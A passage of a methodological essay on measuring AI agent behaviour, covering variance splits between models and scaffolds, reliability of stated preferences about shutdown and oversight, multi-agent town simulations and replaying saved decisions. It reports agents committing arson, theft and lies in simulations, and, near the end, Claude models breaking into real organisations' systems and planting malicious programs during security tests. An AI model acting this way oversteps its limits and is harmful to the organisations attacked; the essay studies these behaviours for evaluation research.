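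Bulut warns against trusting this split, because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a model does well in its only scaffold, and no other model uses that scaffold, we can't tell from the data whether the model or the scaffold produced the result. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only ten models and ten scaffolds. The 95% interval is 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold.

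Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, gave a similar result. In its better-crossed collection of 143 runs, the model accounted for 88% of the variance, the scaffold for 8% and the pairing of the two for 4%. In both cases the teams who submitted the agents chose which model to put in which scaffold, so these are not controlled experiments.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. These shares varied a lot by kind of task. When agents had to find a fact in a long patient history, the scaffold alone accounted for 25%. When they had to complete long data workflows, where success was rare, differences between runs accounted for 40%,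 slightly more than the model.

Scaffolds affected both how often agents gave an answer and how well they scored. On the two kinds of task where these effects could be compared, scaffolds usually differed more in how often agents answered at all than in scores on the questions that agents answered under every scaffold.

### Stated preferences and question formats

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) studied which outcomes models say they prefer. These stated preferences are closer to a disposition than coding and medical scores, which measure what agents can do. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including being shut down, losing their memory between conversations and remaining under human oversight. The questions came in five formats, such as choosing between two situations or saying how much of one outcome the model would trade for another. Each model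 answered every question five times.

Three models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers, so the main analysis covers the other five. For those, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the question format, and the remaining 12.4% was stable across formats. Noise alone could produce some of this dependence on format, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which the format had no effect. The format-dependent share averaged 28% in those studies and never exceeded 44%.

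The components show how reliable the preferences are. The part of a model's preferences that stayed stable had a variance of 0.0279, the part that changed with the format 0.1963, and repeated answers 0.3279. With five formats and five answers each,

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

A study with one format and one answer would have a G of only 0.05. Doubling the number of answers would raise G from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the number of formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching a G of 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

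That projection assumes that new formats would differ from each other as much as the existing ones do. Two of the five correlated at 0.99, because models made a choice in one and predicted the same choice in the other. Adding more formats this similar would produce agreement without testing whether a preference holds more widely. Similarly, six towns with different street names but the same rules for energy, credits and crime are little more than one setup.

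Reliability also varied greatly between outcomes. G was 0.89 for whether a model favoured human oversight, so claims about that preference would probably hold in a different format. For four outcomes, including the deletion of the model's weights, G was estimated at zero. A researcher measuring several outcomes in a town should calculate G for each one, since results for theft might generalise even if results for violence don't.

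### How a small share can hide a large effect

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The models answered either directly or inside one of three scaffolds. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance and the scaffold only 0.5%. These figures alone don't show that scaffolds can be ignored.

The map-reduce scaffold split each question into parts, sent them to separate model calls and combined the replies. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same items. These changes average to a gain of one point, so they add almost nothing to the scaffold's overall effect and appear in the interaction terms instead.

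The changes may not mean that the models became more or less sycophantic. Map-reduce removed the answer options from most of the separate calls, which turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. Gringras found that this kind of format change alone can shift a safety score by about 5 to 20 points.

The scaffold's share is also small because each answer is scored as either safe or unsafe, and yes-or-no results are very noisy. Suppose agents answer safely 60% of the time in one scaffold and 70% in another. If each data point is one answer, the scaffold explains about 1% of the variance. If each data point is an average of 1,000 answers, the same ten-point difference explains about 92%, because averaging removes most of the noise. In a study of towns, the scaffold's share of the variance could therefore be tiny for single decisions but large for total crimes.

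Gringras also calculated how well an overall safety score, averaged over the benchmarks and scaffolds, would rank the models. G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the score might be useless for ranking models or quite good at it. Removing the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, but the interval still began at zero.

### Why the shares disagree

| Study | Model | Setup | Model × setup | Remainder |
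|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, rich environment | 28% | 2% | 4% | 66% |
| Gupta and colleagues, harsh environment | 6% | 2% | 11% | 81% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench, crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% | Excluded |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Gringras, safety answers | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 97.5%, of which the benchmark is 15.1 |

These percentages are shares of different totals. Bulut first estimates each agent's ability from 500 tasks and then divides up only the variance in ability, which excludes the noise from single tasks. Wang and colleagues average over a few dozen tasks and keep the remaining noise in the total. Gringras uses single answers. The choice of total matters even within one dataset. In Hung's study, the format-dependent part of the preferences is 87.6% of the variance that separates models, but 18.6% of all the variance.

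The shares also depend on which models and setups the researchers chose. The model accounts for more of the variance when the models compared differ widely in ability. The SWE-bench runs span almost three years of fast progress, and their success rates range from 0.4% to 79%, which helps explain why the model's share is 81%.

Wang and colleagues show that whether the scaffold or the model matters more can depend on which models are included. On the patient-history tasks, they divided the variation in scores from changing only the scaffold by the variation from changing only the model. The ratio was 0.64 with all five models, so the model mattered more, but 1.45 with only three of them, so the scaffold mattered more. They also cite a ratio of 7.8 from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which used three leading models on programming tasks and argues that scaffolds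 often matter at least as much as models when the models are close in ability.

The choice of setups can remove the model's share of the variance entirely. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents download trade records from an unreliable source. The original scaffold automatically retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the results, and all seven models they compared produced identical output. Zhang and colleagues then gave those decisions back to the models and checked the submitted records against the true ones. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.97 across the eight models they tested this way. A town that recharged its agents automatically would also hide differences between models, since agents on every model would survive.

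Finally, the split depends on which outcome is measured. Haase and colleagues found that the prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas it produced. The model's share varied less, at 41% for originality and 51% for the number of ideas. A statement such as "the model explains half of the behaviour" is therefore incomplete without the outcome, models and setups it applies to.

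### Too few models

Estimating the variance between models takes many models, just as estimating the variance between runs takes many runs. Suppose a researcher knew the true average crime rate of each of four models. If models' rates follow a bell curve, the true variance among models in general could still be anywhere from about a third of the variance estimated from those four to 14 times as large. With ten models, the range narrows to between about half and three times the estimate, and with 20 to between 0.6 and 2.1 times.

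Comparing four models, as Emergence World does, can provide some evidence about those four but very little about how much models differ in general. A researcher who cares only about those four can treat them as a fixed set and compare them without estimating the spread among all models, though the comparison still needs several setups.

A few faulty results can also distort a variance, because it squares every deviation. Bulut found two SWE-bench runs whose detailed results contradicted their reported scores. One listed every task as failed, although the agent had reportedly solved 69.6% of them. Including these two among 168 runs raised the variance of the pairing from 0.29 to 1.67. If a town simulation crashed on the first day and the software recorded an extinction, that run could distort the variance in the same way.

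### Reliable differences in skill

A high G shows that a difference between models persists across the setups sampled, but not what kind of difference it is. Kishore gives a simulated example in which language models graded short texts. The grades were highly reliable and agreed well with human grades, but the models gave longer texts extra credit. Because every model and prompt shared this bias, it counted as part of the signal and made the grades look more reliable.

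Skill can have the same effect in a town. If agents on one model are bad at using tools, they may forget to recharge in every town, and survival will have a high G whether or not they care about surviving. For crime, G is more informative when researchers calculate it for a rate under fixed circumstances, such as how often agents steal when they can't afford to recharge.

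## Separating an agent from its peers

When every agent in a town runs on the same model, an agent's neighbours are copies of it, so a researcher can't tell how much of its behaviour comes from its own tendencies and how much is a reaction to theirs.

Suppose an agent starts *a* crimes per 100 actions without provocation, and answers each crime against it with another crime with probability *r*. In a homogeneous town, the average agent suffers as many crimes as it commits, so its crime rate *x* satisfies

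*x* = *a* + *rx*, which gives *x* = *a* / (1 − *r*)

In a homogeneous world, a retaliator that rarely starts trouble but usually hits back (*a* = 1, *r* = 0.8) has a rate of 5. An instigator that often starts trouble but usually doesn't hit back (*a* = 4, *r* = 0.2) has the same rate. Among neighbours that never commit crimes, the retaliator's rate falls to 1 and the instigator's only to 4. A mixed world can therefore reveal a difference that doesn't show up in homogeneous worlds, provided that nothing else changes along with the neighbours.

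### The mixed world, agent by agent

Akkil and colleagues published each agent's violations in the mixed world of Emergence World:

| Agent | Role | Model | Violations | Share of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 | 3.1% |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 | 1.4% |
| Horizon | World explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 2.0% |
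| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 | 0.07% |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 | 0.6% |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0.1% |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 | 0% |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0% |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations. Anchor, which ran on the same model in the same town, committed three.

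The team also compared each model's rate in this town with its rate among copies of itself:

| Model | Homogeneous world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Claude's small increase comes from a single episode. By day 10, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, and committed no other crimes in 4,122 actions.

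Akkil and colleagues conclude from these figures that norms spread between agents, which they call normative drift. Grok agents behaved better among law-abiding neighbours, and a Claude agent behaved worse among violent ones. They also conclude that violation rates vary with the model rather than the role. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* makes the compatible, more general argument that a model's embedded values and its social context jointly shape what a group does.

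### Did norms spread?

Kade's crimes are weak evidence of a changed norm. All three were against the agent that had burned Kade's home, whereas an agent that had come to accept crime might also have robbed bystanders. Nobody burned anything in the Claude world, so we can't learn from it what a Claude agent does after losing its home. Kade may have had the same disposition in both worlds but met the situation that triggers it in only one.

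Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere they praise the two Claude agents for staying constructive among a "high-violation majority". The first description fits better, since eight of the ten agents broke the rules in at most 2% of their actions. But the Gemini agents lived in the same town and their violation rate fell by only about a fifth, so if the majority restrained Grok, it had much less effect on Gemini.

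Grok agents might also have committed fewer crimes in the mixed world because they had fewer feuds there. In the Grok world, agents retaliated against one another with punches, threats and thefts. The mixed-world figures allow a rough check. Flora and Mira committed 163 violations other than arson. If they had spread these evenly over the other nine agents, about 54 would have targeted the three Grok agents, which committed only ten violations in total. Agents that usually retaliate should have committed more. But Flora and Mira may have chosen other victims, or some Grok agents may have died early, so a researcher would have to look up the victims in the logs.

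The two rates also cover different roles. Grok's 4.6% is an average over ten roles, while its 0.4% covers only the scientist, the architect and the intelligence specialist. Roles could explain the whole drop only if the agents with those three jobs were nearly as peaceful in the Grok world as in the mixed one. That seems unlikely for Blackbox, which threw the first recorded punch in the Grok world, but roles could explain part of the drop. Anyone with the released logs can check by calculating the Grok-world rate for these three agents alone. Even that comparison would rest on one reported mixed world, which may also have used a different version of Grok.

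Other research is mixed on whether agents absorb norms from their neighbours. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) cites evidence that models follow their peers' preferences and that an incorrect majority can mislead them. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out a community's unfamiliar rules, found that they relied only on their own violations and failed to learn from other agents' violations or compliance. An agent may therefore copy an opinion it reads in a conversation but fail to infer a rule from its neighbours' behaviour.

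*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a more direct test. In each round, the experimenter privately asks every agent what it expects others to do and what it thinks others expect of it. If Grok agents stole less in a mixed town than in an all-Grok town but gave the same answers, a lack of opportunity or provocation would explain the drop better than a new norm would. The answers are only more output from the model, but they would make the norm explanation testable.

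### Does conduct follow the model?

The concentration of crime in two Gemini agents is weak evidence that conduct follows the model, because there are only ten agents. Eight of the 45 possible pairs share a model, so even if crime had nothing to do with the model, the two worst offenders would run on the same one 18% of the time. The better evidence is that Gemini agents had a high crime rate in both towns and Claude agents a very low one in both, although Grok's rate differed between the towns.

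Akkil and colleagues say that lying also follows the model, because Gemini agents told ten of the mixed world's twelve verified lies and Claude agents told none. (Their appendix also credits Grok agents with three, which would make the total thirteen.) In the homogeneous worlds, however, Claude agents told 18 verified lies and Gemini agents told five. Claude's zero in the mixed world could easily be due to chance. The 18 lies came from about four episodes among ten agents, so two agents lying at the same rate would produce 0.8 episodes on average, and none about 45% of the time.

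As evidence against the role being the cause, the team compares the risk researcher's 3.6% in the Grok world with its 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed world. This comparison holds the role constant but changes both the model and the neighbours.

### Rotating models through roles

A Latin square removes the link between model and role. This one needs four worlds of four agents:

| Role | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
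|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Claude | Grok | Gemini | GPT |
| Strategist | Grok | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
| Analyst | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Grok |
| Researcher | GPT | Claude | Grok | Gemini |

Each model plays each role once and appears once in each world. If the strategist's role adds two crimes per 100 actions whichever model plays it, it raises each model's average by the same amount, so the differences between models don't change. A world that happens to be violent also affects all four averages equally.

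The cancellation fails if one model responds to a role more strongly than the others do. A single square can't separate that interaction from the effects of models, roles and worlds, so a researcher who expects such an interaction should run several squares with different arrangements.

The same idea works for Emergence World's ten roles. If every model moves down one role in each new world, and the last model moves back to the top, then over a full cycle of ten worlds Gemini and Grok each fill every role three times, and Claude and GPT-5-mini each fill every role twice. Shuffling the order of the roles before each set of ten worlds keeps the same two roles from always going to neighbouring agents that run the same model.

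Rotation doesn't change the mix of neighbours around each model, so the researcher also has to change the peers to find out how a model reacts to them.

### Replacing one agent

The simplest change is to swap the model behind one agent and leave the rest alone. With two models, this gives four kinds of town:

| Agent under study | Nine Claude neighbours | Nine Grok neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Homogeneous Claude town | One Claude agent among Grok agents |
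| Grok | One Grok agent among Claude agents | Homogeneous Grok town |

Comparing cells down a column shows the effect of the agent's own model, and across a row the effect of its neighbours. A study with only homogeneous towns fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both the agent's model and its neighbours.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* shows how much replacing one player can affect a group's outcome. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round to a common pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units after ten rounds, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability. The group reaches exactly 120 if every player contributes 2 units each round.

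Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in all 60 games. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, groups reached it in only 11 of 30. The Qwen3 agent typically contributed its fair share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which leaves the group at 118, two short of the target, if the others contribute exactly their shares. When the group entered the last round needing exactly one fair share from each agent, Qwen3 agents contributed nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini agents in 0.1%.

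The newcomer's own missing payment is enough to explain such a failure, so the success rates alone don't show that it corrupted the group. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which tend to pay slightly more than their share, could still succeed with the same newcomer. An agent's effect on a group therefore depends on both what the agent does and how much room for error the others leave.

The study also shows why rotation has to be thorough. Every model occupied every seat equally often overall, but within each mixture the models kept fixed blocks of seats. This confounds the mixture with the position, as acknowledged in the paper.

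### A focal agent among fixed partners

When researchers replace an agent in a live society, the others can react to the newcomer and so change the conditions it faces. To keep those conditions steadier, researchers can place the agent they are studying (the focal agent) among partners whose behaviour they have fixed in advance.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* did this by seating one model with five scripted players. The table gives the average number of units that the model paid over a game:

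| Model | With five copies of itself | With five players who always pay 0 | With five players who always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The first four models look almost the same when they play with copies of themselves, but they differ greatly with scripted partners. Qwen3 paid more when its partners paid nothing, while Claude, Gemini and GPT paid less. In games with three types of partner, each paying a fixed amount, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in these four models' payments.

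Paying can't help in either scripted condition, because the group can't reach the target if the partners pay nothing, and partners who always pay 4 reach it by themselves. A model that doesn't know this might sensibly pay at first to find out. Payments are harder to justify once earlier rounds have settled the outcome. Qwen3 and Grok paid between 8 and 16 units per game after that point, while the other models paid about 1 or less. Some of these payments may have resulted from arithmetic errors, since the players had to add up the pool themselves.

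Scripted partners can also be used to measure how well an agent tells good partners from bad. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) paired small open models with exploitative and generous strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It scored each model by subtracting its cooperation rate with exploiters from its rate with generous partners, so a score near zero means the model treated both alike. Models tuned to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. In a homogeneous group, this passivity would be hard to distinguish from well-judged trust.

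#### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

The focal-agent design is older than language-model societies. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built more than 80 test scenarios for agents trained by trial and error. Each scenario combined a physical environment with a "background population" of agents that the focal agents had never met. The score was the average reward of the focal agents alone:

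score = (1/*m*) × Σ expected reward of focal agent *i*

where *m* is the number of focal agents. In "resident" scenarios the focal agents are the majority, and in "visitor" scenarios they are the minority. A third kind fills every place with copies of one agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved like it. Emergence World's homogeneous towns resemble this third kind. They are useful to a company that plans to run a whole fleet on one model, but they say little about how that model would behave as a visitor.

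Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward were often less robust among unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own. An agent's success with familiar partners was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave with new ones.

The 2024 Concordia contest applied this design to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents for scenarios such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. The agents then faced unfamiliar scenarios and partners, as both residents and visitors. Their average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five did significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline agent.

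All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, and the teams could change only the scaffold. Differences between entries therefore reflect the scaffolds, and the low scores are weak evidence about current models. To study models, a researcher would keep the scaffold and the held-out partners the same and change only the model.

Background agents in a simulated town need to run on a language model, because a script can't hold a conversation. Researchers should use a downloaded model with fixed prompts, so that these agents stay the same throughout the study. They should also test with several kinds of background agent, because a result obtained with one kind may not hold for others.

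### The social relations model

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they study people in pairs. Malloy (2022), in *ARRMA*, uses the term "pseudounilaterality" for ignoring the effect that each member of a pair has on the other. David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed a remedy, the social relations model, in the late 1970s. It splits the behaviour of person *i* towards person *j* into five parts:

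X<sub>ij</sub> = μ + actor<sub>i</sub> + partner<sub>j</sub> + relationship<sub>ij</sub> + error

*Social Relations Modeling Information* (Kenny, 1998) explains the terms using trust as an example. Sandy's actor effect is how much she trusts people in general, and her partner effect is how much people in general trust her. Her relationship effect towards Mark is any trust in him beyond what her actor effect and his partner effect predict. The term μ is the overall average. Separating a relationship effect from error requires repeated measurements of the same pair.

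In this invented example, the entries are thefts per 100 actions by an agent on the row's model from an agent on the column's model, averaged over enough runs to make the error negligible:

| Thief | Victim A | Victim B | Victim C | Average | Actor effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 7 | 7 | +2 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | |
| Partner effect | −2 | +2 | 0 | | |

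Model A steals from model B at a rate of 10. The overall average is 5, A's actor effect adds 2, and B's partner effect adds 2, so the remaining 1 is the relationship effect.

Homogeneous towns supply only the diagonal, where the rates are 4 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. They make B look like the worst thief, although A steals more than B from every kind of victim. B's own town has more theft because B is easy to rob, perhaps because its agents carry more credits. The difference between two homogeneous towns is

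(actor<sub>B</sub> − actor<sub>A</sub>) + (partner<sub>B</sub> − partner<sub>A</sub>) + (relationship<sub>BB</sub> − relationship<sub>AA</sub>)

which here is −3 + 4 + 1 = 2. No number of repeat runs of those two towns could separate the three parts.

The actor effect is the component closest to what people usually mean by a disposition, such as a tendency to steal. But a disposition is a pattern of conditional probabilities, so it also includes relationship effects that persist over repeated runs. For example, a model that steals only from agents that stole from it first has a stable disposition, even if its average rate of stealing is unremarkable.

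The estimated actor effect also depends on which partners the study includes. In *Mathematics of the SRM*, Kenny analyses ratings among six people, and the estimated actor effects have a variance of 1.77. Analysing the same data in groups of four raises the variance to 2.11, because each person's average is based on fewer partners. Correcting for the number of partners gives an estimate of 1.31 in both cases. Without this correction, a study with few kinds of partner will exaggerate how much models differ.

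Groups of people in these studies need at least four members, because nobody interacts with themselves and the diagonal of the table of pairs is therefore empty. AI models can interact with copies of themselves, so researchers can fill in the whole table. In a town of agents, researchers would also need to record the victim of every crime and how many times each pair met, and to rotate the agents' roles. Arson fits the statistical model poorly, since a burning building may have no single victim.

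Nobody seems to have published a full application of the social relations model to language models, though a few studies come close. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an inspiration, but both speakers in each debate run on the same language model. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) estimates how much agents differ in their influence on their neighbours, which resembles a partner effect. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) studies the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. The language model's effect on proposers remained after a correction for related observations, but most of its effects on responders didn't. A natural next study would build a full table of language models as thieves and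 victims.

### Varying the share of each model

Replacing a single agent shows what one newcomer does. To find out whether a group changes gradually or suddenly, researchers have to vary the share of each kind of agent.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for users with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and then to turn the strategies into code. Running large groups therefore took little compute. The team mixed the two kinds of strategy in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players, drawing 200 groups for each mixture, and found that how well the groups fared differed substantially between models.

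The rules of one of their games show why the mixture matters. Players harvest a shared resource that regrows, and each either holds back or takes twice as much. If a fixed share *c* of the players always holds back and the rest never do, the stock eventually settles at

(3*c* − 2) / *c*²

of its maximum, as long as *c* is above two-thirds.

| Share that holds back | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|
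| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 70% | 20% |
| Two-thirds or less | 0% |

Replacing one restrained player in ten with a greedy one lowers the collective outcome by 14 points when everyone else is restrained, but by 43 points when it reduces the share of restrained players from 80% to 70%. The greedy player behaves identically in both cases, so a study that tested only one mixture could find it almost harmless or nearly ruinous, depending on the mixture.

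The mix of models also changes if users copy whichever agents earn the most. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, this selection favoured the model that contributed least when the whole population was a single group of six. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups reached the target in 47% of games under selection, compared with 76% when every model was equally likely. In a population of 30, still playing in groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share. Willis and colleagues found that selfish strategies came to dominate larger groups. The two results are compatible because Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that played together, while *Cooperation Without Adaptation* enlarged the population from which it drew the groups.

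*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) also identifies group size as a key influence on agents' collective behavior. A researcher who varies the share of each model should therefore keep the number of agents constant, which is difficult in a town where agents die. Emergence World's mixed world began with ten agents on four models and ended with three, so both its size and its mixture changed. Its 15-day averages combine periods with different populations, and a fairer comparison would use only the days before the first death.

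## Replaying single decisions and testing them elsewhere

Even when a researcher controls an agent's neighbours, the agent's crime rate averages over thousands of turns in very different situations. The researcher can test directly how the model tends to act in one of those situations by replaying it many times from a saved log. This works because the model's next action depends only on the text it reads, its settings and chance.

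### How to replay a decision

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on how long-running agents should manage the text they read, describes the simplest form of the method. The researcher keeps the history before a decision fixed, changes only what the model reads at that point, and compares repeated samples. Rerunning the whole task is a poorer test because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

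In a simulated town, the procedure has five steps:

1. Find the decisions on which the outcome turned.
2. Restore everything the model read before the decision, including its memories and tool descriptions, and use the same model version and settings.
3. Sample the model's next action many times, to see how likely the original choice was.
4. Give the same text to other models.
5. Edit one part of the text at a time and sample again.

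Finding the decisions requires restarting the town from saved points. The other steps use only the saved text, so 200 samples of one decision need at most 200 ordinary model calls.

A single choice can be a fluke, so it helps to sample the same decision repeatedly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of the models, an unreleased research model, stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. But when the investigators restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. Someone who read only the original transcript would have overestimated the model's restraint. The model might still have stopped later in the other reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions,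 it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent.

### Finding the decisions that mattered

Reading the log is an unreliable way to find a turning point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took 47 failed attempts by coding agents and restarted the agents from points along each attempt, about 331 times per attempt. If V(t) is the probability of success after step t, then step t cost the agent

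V(t − 1) − V(t)

The team also asked four language models to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. The models named a step in 162 answers. In 107 of those, the measured chance of success didn't fall at the named step, and in only seven was the step within the interval containing the largest drop. The team also tested ten steps from a human reader's answers, and five showed no drop. With as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step, the team would miss many small drops, but it should have been able to detect a step that ruined an attempt.

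The same method works for a town if V is the probability of an outcome such as extinction or a fire, but rerunning the town from before a decision can mislead. Suppose an agent writes a diary entry and then burns down the library, which it does half the time in that situation. If a researcher goes back to before the diary entry and lets the town run on afresh, the library burns in only half of the reruns. That drop comes from redoing the later decision about the fire, but it makes the diary entry look as if it mattered. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves that in a simple four-step chain, an irrelevant step and the decisive one have exactly the same apparent effect on every run. Shen and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing the chance of the outcome just before and just after each decision. In the library example, the chance of a fire stays at 50% after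 the diary entry and rises to 100% after the decision to burn the library.

Resampling also misses decisions that a model always makes the same way. If an agent burns the library in every sample, redoing the decision changes nothing, however much the fire harmed the town. Mahale calls this kind of zero effect the absence of a measurement. To measure the effect, the researcher has to force a different decision, such as walking away, and see what happens to the town.

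### An arson decision

The counts in this example are invented. An agent running on model A burned down the library on day six. A rival had burned the agent's home three days earlier, and the agent's memory also contained two earlier fires it had set itself. The researcher samples the decision 200 times in each version with model A, then does the same with model B, whose town was peaceful.

| What the model reads | Model A burns the library | Model B burns the library |
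|---|---|---|
| The saved text | 120 (60%) | 16 (8%) |
| Different weather | 116 (58%) | 18 (9%) |
| No record of the rival's attack | 30 (15%) | 14 (7%) |
| A neutral description of the arson tool | 114 (57%) | 15 (7.5%) |
| No record of the agent's own earlier fires | 64 (32%) | 12 (6%) |

Model A sets the fire in 60% of samples (95% interval about 53% to 67%), so the fire was not a chance result. If it had set the fire in only four of 200 samples, the town's later history would have depended on an unlikely draw. Changing the weather makes no clear difference, so editing the text does not by itself change the rate. Removing the rival's attack cuts the rate to a quarter, which suggests that model A sets the fire mostly in retaliation. The wording of the tool hardly affects the rate.

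Model A also burns the library about half as often when it can't read about its own earlier fires, so part of the 60% comes from repeating its earlier behavior. Anthropic measured a similar tendency in Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of the four incidents. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it.

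Edits can add options as well as remove text. The research model's task was impossible because its target had shut down. When the investigators edited its instructions to let it end such a task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering the problem. Similarly, an agent in a town might burn a rival's house because the town has no working police, and the researcher could test this by adding a way to get compensation.

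Model B burns the library in only 8% of samples of the same saved text, so the two models respond differently to this situation. If model B had also reached 60%, the situation would explain the fire, and the researcher would need to find out why model A's agents had ended up in it. Replaying a random sample of decisions from both towns can separate the two explanations. These crime rates are also invented:

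| Source of the decisions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's town | 6% | 3% |
| Model B's town | 1% | 0.5% |

Crime is twelve times as common in model A's town as in model B's. But when both models face the same decisions, model A commits only twice as many crimes as model B. The remaining factor of six comes from the situations in model A's town, which are more tempting for either model. Model A's agents may have created those situations through their earlier choices, or the situations may have resulted from an early accident.

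### What a saved context can distort

In a replay, the other models read text that the first model wrote much of, so they have to continue from a plan they might never have made and actions they might never have taken. Anthropic gave nine models decisions from three of its incidents and also ran a simulated version of the task from the beginning. In the simulation, a severely harmful act could be planting a malicious program or breaking into a third party's system. The replay figures are approximate.

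| Model | Held back at Mythos 5's decision | Held back at the research model's decision | Severely harmful act when starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 33% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 25% | 12% |

Opus 5 looks like one of the safest models in one replay and one of the most dangerous in the other. Anthropic warns that replays may not reliably show how a model would behave on its own, and considers runs from the beginning a better test.

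Choosing dramatic moments adds another bias. In all three replays, the model that had written the transcript was the least likely to hold back, or tied for least likely. It may have been the most reckless, but Anthropic chose each moment because that model had misbehaved there, and this choice alone would make it rank lower. A researcher who replays only turns on which an agent set a fire will also overestimate how often agents do so. A better method is to define a class of decisions in advance, such as every turn on which an agent whose home had burned stood near a building it could burn, and sample from that class at random. Most of these turns will be uneventful, but they are needed to estimate how often agents set fires.

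Some histories can't be restored. Shen and colleagues could rebuild the exact state for only 70 of 94 attempts, because the others contained output that changed each time the commands ran.

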